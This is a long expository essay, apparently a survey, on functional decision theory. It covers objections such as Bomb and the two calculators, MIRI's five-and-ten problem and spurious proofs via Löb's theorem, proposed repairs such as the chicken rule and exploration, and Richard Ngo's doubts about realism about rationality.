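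Supposing that FDT returns "two boxes" also conflicts with probability theory. The agent has to stay certain of elementary arithmetic under this supposition, or she cannot calculate anything, but elementary arithmetic entails that FDT returns "one box". She is then certain of some axioms while giving no credence to something they entail, which violates the ordinary rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preference. Schwarz doubts this because Joyce's proof assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

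He also considers a case in which FDT returns B in one decision problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that it returns A in the first problem, does she still hold fixed that it returns B′ in the second? If she doesn't, she may choose an act today because of the advantages of some other act in an unrelated problem.

Supporters have concentrated on the probabilities. Demski pointed to logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, which does not require certainty about everything one's beliefs entail. He added that researchers had so far used it only to define a kind of conditional probability, closer in spirit to EDT than to FDT. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), separates the agent's language from the theorist's. An agent who supposes that a sentence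 and its negation are both true is using "not" in a nonstandard way. A theorist describing her can keep the standard "not", and in the theorist's language her probabilities still obey the usual axioms.

Either answer might save the formalism, but an agent in Newcomb's problem also needs to know which probabilities to use. Kocurek suggests that she try other interpretations of the words in the supposition and see what is true under them. He grants that the range of interpretations is vast and that his suggestion is not a complete theory.

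### Does the supposition have to be impossible?

Schwarz could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Agents of that kind are possible, even if they don't follow FDT.

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, turns this question into a proposal. The phrase "my decision algorithm" has two readings, much as "the winning number" does in a lottery. If the winning number is 7, then 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different number could have won. Similarly, the agent could have run a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected this supposition, but it involves nothing impossible. Since the predictor studies whichever function the agent has, her prediction would have been different too. Kocurek thinks FDT's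 supporters still get the answers they want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

The twin prisoner's dilemma, which is not on Kocurek's list, looks harder. If an agent supposes that she runs an algorithm that cooperates, nothing follows about her twin, who is a separate person with her own algorithm. To conclude that the twin would cooperate too, the agent must hold fixed that they both run the same algorithm, and Kocurek's reading alone doesn't require her to do that.

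The proposal also works best for agents who are unsure how they decide, as most people are. Kocurek notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind, and such an agent may be able to read its own source code. If it is certain that it would run the same function whatever that function returned, it faces the impossible supposition again.

### Predictors who look at something else

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without running the agent's function or anything like it. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes by nationality. She might also go by people's past choices, or paint a box in the agent's favourite colour. She doesn't need to be very accurate either, since with the usual payoffs a follower of EDT takes one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. MacAskill argues that on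 the natural reading FDT treats nationality as a mere correlation and so recommends taking two boxes, and that the same is true for the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice. But the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

Several people replied under his post that taking two boxes is right here, as it is against the predictor who goes by eye colour. One commenter pointed out that a follower of EDT who knows he is English will also take both boxes, because no Englishman who takes one box finds the million. This reply is convincing when the agent knows which group he belongs to. If the predictor uses a trait the agent can't observe in himself, such as a gene, the agent's choice is still evidence about what is in the box, and followers of EDT and FDT choose differently.

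Demski conceded more, agreeing that FDT seems to recommend two boxes more often than its supporters would like. He treated this as a requirement for a future theory of logical counterfactuals. He imagined a Scot who takes two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the Scot had taken one box, perhaps that 10% would have done so too, though this might be too few people to change the prediction. On this view, dependence comes in degrees, but no one, including Demski, had a way to measure it.

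MacAskill argued more broadly that without an account of these counterfactuals, FDT is a "promissory note" rather than a theory. He doubted that the obvious account would help, because the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would presumably have different laws of nature and no atoms, so nothing in it would be worth choosing. Demski replied that CDT has a similar gap, since its followers take the causal structure of a problem as given. He also argued that causal counterfactuals must in the end be mathematical ones, because physics is mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can change the state of a physical system by hand and then run its laws forward, which is well defined even if the initial change breaks a physical law. Demski then withdrew that argument.

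Schwarz also rejects the claim that causal decision theorists suppose impossible things. When they imagine taking one box, he says, they imagine a world in which the agent's decision function returns "one box". One LessWrong commenter called this dubious. Under David Lewis's version of CDT, the agent considers the closest possible world in which she acts differently, and one can just as fairly ask whether there is a fact about which world is closest. So CDT also has a foundational gap, though the comparison doesn't show that the two gaps are the same size.

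### Where the answer jumps

MacAskill next considers a physical condition S, similar to the lesion in the smoking problem. S makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Nobody is predicting anything, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. He then changes the case so that somebody looks at S, sees that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now want to take one box, and he thinks it arbitrary that a person in the middle of the causal chain should matter so much. He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor, so that somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must switch FDT's answer from two boxes to one.

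A commenter known as Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, rejected MacAskill's assumption. He would draw a graph in which S comes before the agent's decision whether or not anyone looks at it, so she should take both boxes in either case. He and others replied to the long series by saying that good decisions often change abruptly. For example, if one hotel's price rises gradually, a traveller will at some point switch to the other hotel.

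The hotel case is slightly different because the traveller hardly cares which one she gets at the moment of switching. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if there is no arrow from the agent's function to the prediction. If the arrow appeared all at once and the predictor were 99% accurate, taking one box would suddenly be better by $979,000.

The agent can smooth this out by being uncertain whether the arrow exists. Let p be her probability that it does. Taking one box is better by p × $979,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000, which is zero when p is about 0.001. As p rises past that point, she switches gradually, like the traveller. So the reply works if dependence has degrees, or if the agent can be unsure whether it is present. The second option assumes that there is a fact about whether it is present.

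*When to take one box, when to take two*, an August 2026 preprint defending CDT, uses a similar series more constructively. It starts with a smoking problem in which a lesion affects people's desires, moves to one in which the lesion affects their decision rule, and after a further step reaches the standard Newcomb problem. It defends the causal answer throughout and invites opponents to say where they first disagree. It suggests that FDT should agree with CDT about smoking even when the lesion affects the decision rule, since other people who share the agent's function make no difference to her in that problem. If so, FDT's supporters have to explain what changes later in the series, and they would presumably point to the introduction of a prediction based on the agent's own function.

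### Two calculators

There may be no fact about whether a prediction depends on the agent's own function. MacAskill gives the example of a foreign calculator that displays a dash exactly when an ordinary one doesn't.

| Calculation | Ordinary display | Foreign display |
|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | –7336 |
| 1048 − 6288 | –5240 | 5240 |

If the dash means "negative" in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign, so it computes a different function. If the foreigners use the dash for positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function in another notation. The circuits are the same under either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that nothing physical settles which function a device computes, so nothing settles whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's function. An FDT agent should take one box under one interpretation and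 two under the other.

The calculator example is less damaging than the general claim. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. The foreign calculator would display –3159 under both interpretations, because the negative of a sum depends on the sum. A commenter on MacAskill's post made a related point about a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes". The agent can treat this as the counterpart of "two boxes", because the differences between her and the simulation don't matter to the problem.

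MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. Most accounts of computation allow many ways of mapping physical states onto symbols, so a single process may count as computing many functions at once. Under some mapping, part of the American economy might match the agent's decision function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different, and the economy is clearly irrelevant to the boxes. Demski agreed that a good account must exclude such cases and called this one of the main obstacles. He also thought he needed facts about computation for other reasons, since whether an organism is suffering seemed to him to depend on what it computes.

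A later commenter on LessWrong proposed a test under which two programs count as the same if knowing the output of one helps work out the other's. In his example, an agent's twin runs the same program in a language that swaps capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so she can infer her twin's choice from her own without running the twin's program. The test would probably exclude the economy, because one would have to compute the function before designing a mapping to fit the answer. The commenter admits that the test applies only to programs that take enough work to run for a shortcut to be noticeable.

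*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes similarity between non-identical agents as a second unsolved problem for FDT, separate from logical counterfactuals. The essay argues that without a solution, FDT would become "Self-FDT", whose followers cooperate reliably only with exact copies of themselves, down to the source code.

### Predictions that always agree

Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* on 29 June 2026. The essay repeats the objections about algorithms, then tries to repair FDT with ordinary probabilities. The agent would ask how much money she should expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box". That question is clear, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that the repair turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. If a gene is correlated with taking two boxes and the predictor tests for the gene, learning that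 her algorithm returns "one box" is evidence that she lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, even though FDT was supposed to ignore such evidence.

Counting only news about other algorithms does not help either. Suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more inclined to smoke. An agent's decision not to smoke is then good news about what that algorithm did, so under the repaired theory she should not smoke. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a kind of dependence between algorithms other than correlation, which he thinks does not exist.

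Bentham's Bulldog adds a new case in which a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene and puts $3,000 in the opaque box of anyone who lacks it. Another runs simulations that are also 99.9% accurate and are wrong about exactly the people whose gene and choice don't match, so the two predictors always agree. He says FDT recommends taking two boxes if the predictor tested for the gene and one box if it ran a simulation. He finds this absurd because it cannot matter which predictor filled the box if their predictions are always the same.

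Two commenters answered that FDT recommends two boxes in both cases. When someone's choice departs from her gene, the simulation follows the gene, so a different output from her decision function would not have changed the simulation. This answer is right if the two predictors would still have agreed had her function returned a different output. If they agree only about actual people, the simulation might have followed her function while the gene test stayed the same. Deciding between these possibilities requires the counterfactual that FDT's supporters have not yet defined.

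Bentham's Bulldog had counted Soares's co-author Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who adopts FDT. In a correction in the essay, he writes that Levinstein does not adopt it and that no academic decision theorist does.

### Bomb

MacAskill traces the problems about nationality, jumps and calculators to FDT's missing account of dependence. He allows that a great deal of work might produce a version without them, but he thinks any version would still fail in a case he calls Bomb.

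The agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent before filling the boxes. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

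Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. From the standpoint of someone who has not yet looked into the boxes, the two policies cost

- Right: $100
- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (the cost of burning to death)

so Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Since the predictor runs a nearly perfect simulation, nobody has to settle a hard question about similar algorithms, and a complete theory of logical counterfactuals would leave the answer as it is.

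MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb can see that Left brings death and Right costs $100.

Some commenters thought the case was underspecified. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it took Left, and the real agent, who sees a bomb, must be facing the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion. In that case, even an updateless agent takes Right. The problem arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* rewrites the case so that the predictor forecasts exactly what the agent will do on seeing a bomb, and the updateless agent again chooses Left. Another commenter suspected that the example exploits people's fear of tiny chances of disaster,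 and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. But an agent who sees a $1,000 fine in Left and takes it to avoid paying $100 still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on the threat of death.

Demski defended Left directly, because he judges policies by the probabilities that define the problem. On his view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet foolish. Demski also held that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and in Bomb, agents who take Left almost never see a bomb.

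MacAskill answered an earlier version of this argument with an example. Someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her original beliefs, she should still choose avocado, which is silly. Demski had the better argument here. The taster can adopt the policy of taking whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, and by her original beliefs that policy beats always taking avocado. An updateless agent does respond to evidence, and departs from ordinary updating only when its response to one observation affects what happens under another, as in Bomb.

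Other replies criticised Guaranteed Payoffs. Parfit's hitchhiker, once she is safely in the city, is certain that paying only loses her $1,000, so under the principle she should not pay. Vaniver gave the example of a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but a predictor pays her winnings only if she would pay when she loses. Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 a toss on average, but an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would not pay after losing, so she never collects any winnings. Vaniver also admitted that considering everything connected with an act, instead of only its effects, needs a justification, and that the existing case was less compelling than he would like.

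These examples show the drawbacks of holding the principle, and MacAskill can accept them. He says that one should become a person who pays, but that paying is still irrational when the time comes. The essay on commitment starts from the opposing side and reaches almost the same position. It asks readers to promise themselves now that they will always do what it would have been good to commit to, including taking Left. Its author regards counterfactuals as a separate question that commitment does not help answer.

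### Who ends up richer

Schwarz replies that whether followers of FDT do better depends on whom one compares. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. Among people who have received the demand, followers of CDT lose a dollar and followers of FDT are ruined. Over whole lifetimes, followers of FDT may do better, because blackmailers mostly leave them alone. Schwarz prefers to ask how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He grants that he can't prove, from premises both sides accept, that his test is better or that refusing to pay is wrong.

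Restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't settle it. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box. Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" on this point. He proposed defining the best policy on single-player game trees, which give every chance event a stated probability and cannot represent unfair problems. The definition is clear, but it scores a policy from the start of the tree. Causal decision theorists will not accept that score as neutral, because they want each choice to be best from the point at which the agent makes it.

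A careful definition of fairness need not favour FDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), a preprint, shows that average payoff cannot rank theories without further assumptions, because agents may have false beliefs and the world may reward or punish them for the theory they hold. When it excludes both possibilities, it derives that CDT does better than EDT and that a third theory, PDT, does best of all.

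Schwarz thinks FDT agents do worse even over a lifetime in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy. One reader objected that if every father's choice must match his son's, the story requires an endless line of miserable ancestors and contradicts itself. Schwarz answered that the match was only meant to be probable.

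The comparison is still lopsided, because the happy follower of CDT also owes his existence to his father following FDT. If fathers and sons shared a theory, most of the childless sons would never have been born. Schwarz would presumably call this irrelevant to a man who already exists, and the disagreement is the same one as in Bomb.

Schwarz also thinks that an engineer could get most of FDT's practical benefits by changing what agents care about. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners get one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's years as much as her own adds the two sentences together. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and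 sometimes better, so a follower of CDT with these preferences stays silent. If she were also vengeful, she would refuse to pay blackmailers. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because such situations almost never arise.

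## The five-and-ten problem in MIRI's own account of 2018

Researchers at MIRI also regarded counterfactuals as an unsolved problem. *Decision Theory* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, lists logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant posted it on LessWrong on 31 October 2018, about five months after Yudkowsky and Soares revised their paper. MIRI published the same text on its blog, and a version of it is part of Demski and Garrabrant's longer article, *Embedded Agency* (2019).

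An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to results and look for the presses that work best. A robot inside the world it is trying to change has no such function, because its own action is one more fact about that world.

### A program that takes the smaller bill

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. LessWrong's *5 and 10* describes a bad argument for taking the $5. The agent knows that it always takes the larger amount, so if it took the $5, $5 would have to be more than $10, and therefore it should take the $5. A person would see that this is absurd, but a carefully written program can make much the same mistake.

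Demski and Garrabrant use two short programs, each of which can refer to the source code of both.

- U is the universe. It returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The number U returns is the agent's payoff.
- A is the agent. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

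If the proof search is long enough, A always returns 5. This is surprising because taking the $5 is obviously worse, so one would expect A to find no proof that it is better and to return 10 by default.

The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. The system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. This is surprising because one might expect it to be able to prove this for any statement.

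Now let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. A's search is long enough to find it. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U returns 5. It is therefore true that if A returns 5, U returns 5.
4. A does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. It is therefore true that if A returns 10, U returns 0.
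5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only logic and the source code of the two programs, so A's proof system can reproduce it.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
7. A finds a proof that favours the $5, and returns 5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. In standard logic, "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" means only that either A does not return 10 or U returns 0. Since A returns 5, this is true, and so is "if A returns 10, then U returns 10". The two statements do not conflict, because together they imply only that A does not return 10. P therefore contains no information about what the $10 bill would have been worth, and the absurdity arises because A uses P as though it did.

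Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the same mistake in agents that do not rely on proofs a "spurious counterfactual". They stress that the error is stable. A never takes the $10, so it never gets experience that would correct its estimate, and thinking longer only makes it more likely to find the proof.

One reader asked why the same argument doesn't show that A takes the $10. Demski answered that A's source code takes the $5 if it finds a proof favouring the $5, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. Another reader explained that the mirror-image argument fails because a proof that the $10 is better does not rule out A also finding a proof that the $5 is better. To rule that out, A's proof system would have to prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

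A third reader objected that nothing had gone wrong, since nobody had programmed A to maximize its payoff. Demski replied that a designer who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent by accident, and that somebody had once seriously proposed something like it. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes a similar agent, from Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of UDT, that searches for proofs that a given action leads to a given payoff. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such agents were vulnerable to spurious proofs. Fallenstein (2013) wrote about the problem again in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, after a MIRI workshop. MIRI had therefore known about the problem for several years before it published FDT.

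### Changing the search

A less lopsided agent would search through proofs from shortest to longest, accept any that show what its actions yield, and then take the better action. In the example it takes the $10, because it can read the true payoffs directly from U's code. But suppose someone replaces U with a program that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse. A genuine proof now has to work through the complicated code, while a spurious proof can bypass it and stay short, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

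Garrabrant had also informally conjectured a link between the length of proofs and genuine counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if those axioms prove that action 1 pays 10. Nearly every mathematician believes the axioms are consistent, so it seems that action 1 would pay 10. But if the agent takes action 1, the axioms must prove that it pays 10, and therefore prove their own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so it is easy to prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. The post argues that readers should trust their intuition and deny that getting nothing is a genuine consequence of taking action 1.

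Demski prefers to have the agent search for the highest payoff it can prove an action yields. The agent then takes the $10 because it can prove that doing so yields 10 and can't prove that taking the $5 yields more. He calls this method a pretty good tool for agents that rely on proofs, though it fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

### Acting against a proof of one's own action

Another repair is the chicken rule. If an agent proves that it will take one action, it takes the other. The name refers to playing chicken with the universe.

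The rule removes the spurious proof from the original example. It is easy to prove from U's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If there were also a proof that taking the $10 yields 0, the two results together would prove that the agent takes the $5. But an agent that found this proof would take the $10, and the proof would be wrong. So if the proof system is consistent, it cannot prove that taking the $10 yields 0. Garrabrant wrote that an agent with this rule will prove, given enough time, that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 10.

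In exchange, the agent must be ready to act against its own interests by taking the $5 if it proves that it will take the $10. With a consistent proof system this never happens, but the agent can also never prove what it will do, however well it reasons. Garrabrant pointed out a more practical weakness, which is that the rule is designed for an idealized system that proves everything that follows from what it has already proved. A program with a limited search might fail to prove "I take the $5" and still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule would then not apply, and the agent could use the longer statement to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

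### Exploring at random

Demski and Garrabrant think that a little uncertainty, which people often suggest as a solution, often fails to solve the problem. The argument for it is that a program may know its own code perfectly but can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly, so it should never give any action a probability of zero. But an agent that is 95% sure of being in the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

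Uncertainty can also make a counterfactual well defined without making it reasonable. For example, an agent might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would also make it insane, with bad results. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and it keeps going left. Its probabilities are correct, even though the damage would cause the bad results rather than the path itself.

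In a stronger version, called epsilon-exploration, the agent actually takes each action with some small probability. After enough similar choices, it learns from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure what it will do. This is close to the chicken rule, with probabilities in place of proofs.

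Exploration can be dangerous because some actions are irreversible. Garrabrant gave the example of an agent that tries shutting itself off. An agent could instead simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently and learn from those, but this works only if nothing else in its environment rewards or punishes it for what it does in the simulations.

A bigger difficulty is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it is the agent's normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who would not steal even if he could get away with it. A random theft may be profitable because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a single lapse worth punishing. An agent that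 normally steals will not get the job. If the agent learns about stealing only from its random thefts, it may wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy. An agent can make the same kind of mistake in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can forecast everything about it except its random choices.

The commenter Gurkenglas proposed keeping the chance of exploration infinitely small, so that the agent never really explores but its calculations never divide by zero. Garrabrant answered that a truly private source of randomness lets an agent implement CDT, which doesn't help with copies and predictors. He then added to the problem a twin with the same source code and a checker that gives both agents nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. Since the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its expected payoff is 5 + 5p. But by Löb's theorem it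 can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes the payoff 5 − 5p. If the agent defaults to the $5 when it proves two conflicting formulas, both twins take the $5, as the agent proved.

Gurkenglas replied that the twin would have the same tiny chance of deviating, so the agent could not prove what the twin would do, and that choosing the $10 would have an expected payoff of almost exactly 10. Giving the twin the same probabilities as the agent is reasonable if they are exact copies. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent's control over a rough model of itself should decrease as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to calculate by how much.

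### The consequences for FDT

With the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, an FDT agent takes the $10. The agent's graph has arrows from its decision function to the bill it takes and from the bill to its wealth, so setting the function to "take the $10" gives $10. But someone had to draw that graph, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. They think making this separation is most of the work.

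The more ambitious version of FDT, with its undefined "true" operator, would have left this work to the agent. Suppose the operator were defined so that whatever the agent can prove from a mathematical sentence counts as what would follow if the sentence were true. An FDT agent with access to its own code could then calculate a payoff of 5 for taking the $5 and 0 for taking the $10, and it would take the $5. The agent would have followed its rule, since 5 is more than 0, but a rule to choose the output with the best consequences can lead to a bad choice when the agent is wrong about those consequences. If FDT is a framework and not a specific theory, as Demski also holds in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the five-and-ten problem tests each way of completing it.

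Some readers thought the puzzle had a simple explanation. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the use of the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and its author expects that other formal systems could avoid the five-and-ten problem without much difficulty. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to inferring how good an action is from the fact that one takes it. Both criticisms correctly place A's error at step 4 of the argument. Demski agreed that the problem disappears if the agent thinks only about its environment and ignores what it knows about its own code.

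Humans seem to do something like this. A person about to take the $10 can imagine holding the $5 instead without asking what could have made her take it. If she asks, she may conclude that she would have to be blind to take it, but she still knows that she would be $5 poorer. Demski described the remaining task as working out how to be "selectively blind" in a way that reliably gives good results. Deciding what the agent should ignore is hard. If it ignores its own code altogether, it also ignores the fact that its twin runs the same code, which is FDT's reason for cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

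Demski and Garrabrant also consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that each agent invents its own. They concede that they may be fooling themselves by looking for correct ones, but they do not think this removes the mystery, because people manage to take the $10 and nobody can fully explain how.

Demski and Garrabrant don't think UDT completes the theory either. They illustrate its appeal with a card game in which Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and she loses $1 each time she has a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents. An updateless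 agent therefore hides even a low card. Demski and Garrabrant object that this method requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent must be able to think of new ones.

### Why MIRI worked on decision theory

*Comment on decision theory*, a short 2018 post by MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger, explains why the institute worked on decision theory. It repeats what he had written on social media a year earlier. Bensinger denies that MIRI was trying to ensure that advanced AI systems would follow a decision theory. He says it worked on the subject because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were confusing, which he took as a sign of gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. He compares decision theory to probability theory. Someone might use trial and error to build a machine that reasons well about probabilities, as evolution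 did with humans, but would be "flying blind" while designing it.

Bensinger also quotes Soares, who describes the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes a function's output large. The input is the AI's next action, and the output is how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. Soares wants a principled decision theory so that researchers can pick the right version of that "if", and the five-and-ten agent uses a wrong one.

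*Embedded Agency* gives a similar explanation. Demski and Garrabrant present their questions as an intellectual puzzle. They worry that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts to think about agency, and that future developers may still be using those concepts when they build powerful systems. They do not expect poor counterfactual reasoning to make future AI systems fail.

These aims are compatible with the main claims in the FDT paper. Someone can believe that FDT gives better answers than CDT and EDT and still think that nobody understands the counterfactuals it depends on. Soares's remark about choosing the right "if" suggests he thought finding it was a large part of the goal.

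Researchers disagree more about how serious the gap is. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the basic concepts are wrong, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares saw only a technical difficulty. The five-and-ten problem gives some support to the milder view, because everybody knows that the agent should take the $10 and only a formal account of the reason is missing. But an agent that reasons about its own code can fail to take the $10 even though the problem involves no predictors or copies.

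## Whether there is one correct decision theory

People who search for the right account of logical counterfactuals usually assume that one exists. In September 2018, the month before Demski and Garrabrant published *Decision Theory*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned an outlook behind this assumption in a LessWrong post. He called the outlook "realism about rationality", by analogy with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

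### Momentum and fitness

A realist about rationality expects reasoning and intelligence to resemble momentum, whereas Ngo expected them to resemble evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Fitness depends on almost everything about the organism's body, genes and surroundings, so a formula would have to describe them all.

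According to Ngo, this outlook makes several beliefs seem natural. One is that an "ideal" decision theory exists. Others on his list are that

- a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general;
- a given body of evidence supports one objectively right degree of belief in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power;
- some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics;
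- contradictory preferences are very bad even if they lead to no clear harm.

Ngo wrote mainly to explain his doubts, not to prove them, and he did not claim that all of these beliefs are false. He doubted them mainly because human and animal minds, human concepts and artificial neural networks are all messy. He considered the objection that messy human minds cope well with problems evolution never prepared them for, which might point to some general principle. He answered that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalize.

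A conversation about morality prompted the post. Ngo said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so they could accept some contradictions among them. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend also thought such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if Ngo had a vastly larger brain. Ngo answered that there might be no canonical way to "scale me up".

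In a later comment, which by 2020 he considered a better summary of his doubt than the post, he wrote that some concepts are useful within their ordinary range but become incoherent at extremes. One organism can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" is probably meaningless. Similarly, one mind can be more intelligent than another even if perfect rationality does not exist.

The two versions of Ngo's doubt have different consequences for counterfactuals. If good reasoning is only messy, there could still be a right answer about what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's function had returned "two boxes". FDT's formula might even be correct, but no short rule would give the answer in every case, and someone would have to work out the graph for each problem separately.

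If perfect rationality is incoherent, there may be no correct decision theory. A perfect reasoner would know every mathematical fact, including what its own program returns, so it could compare its options only by supposing that one of those facts was false. There may then be no right logical counterfactual, just as there is no perfectly fit organism. Two researchers could adopt different conventions for these counterfactuals without either being mistaken.

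A concept can have clear cases as well as unclear ones, and it seems clear that exact copies of a program would all change together. Ngo's argument therefore doesn't show that the problem is this severe, but it does make it less safe to assume that the same notion must extend to every rough model of an agent.

### Who accepts realism, and who needs it

Demski rejected realism, even though he was looking for a theory of counterfactuals. riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, quotes him as denying that there is "a true decision theory out there in the world". Demski said he worked on the foundations of agency because something still confused him even after he gave up the idea of a true theory. He also thought making AI safe looked fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about what they use words like "agency" and "decision theory" to describe.

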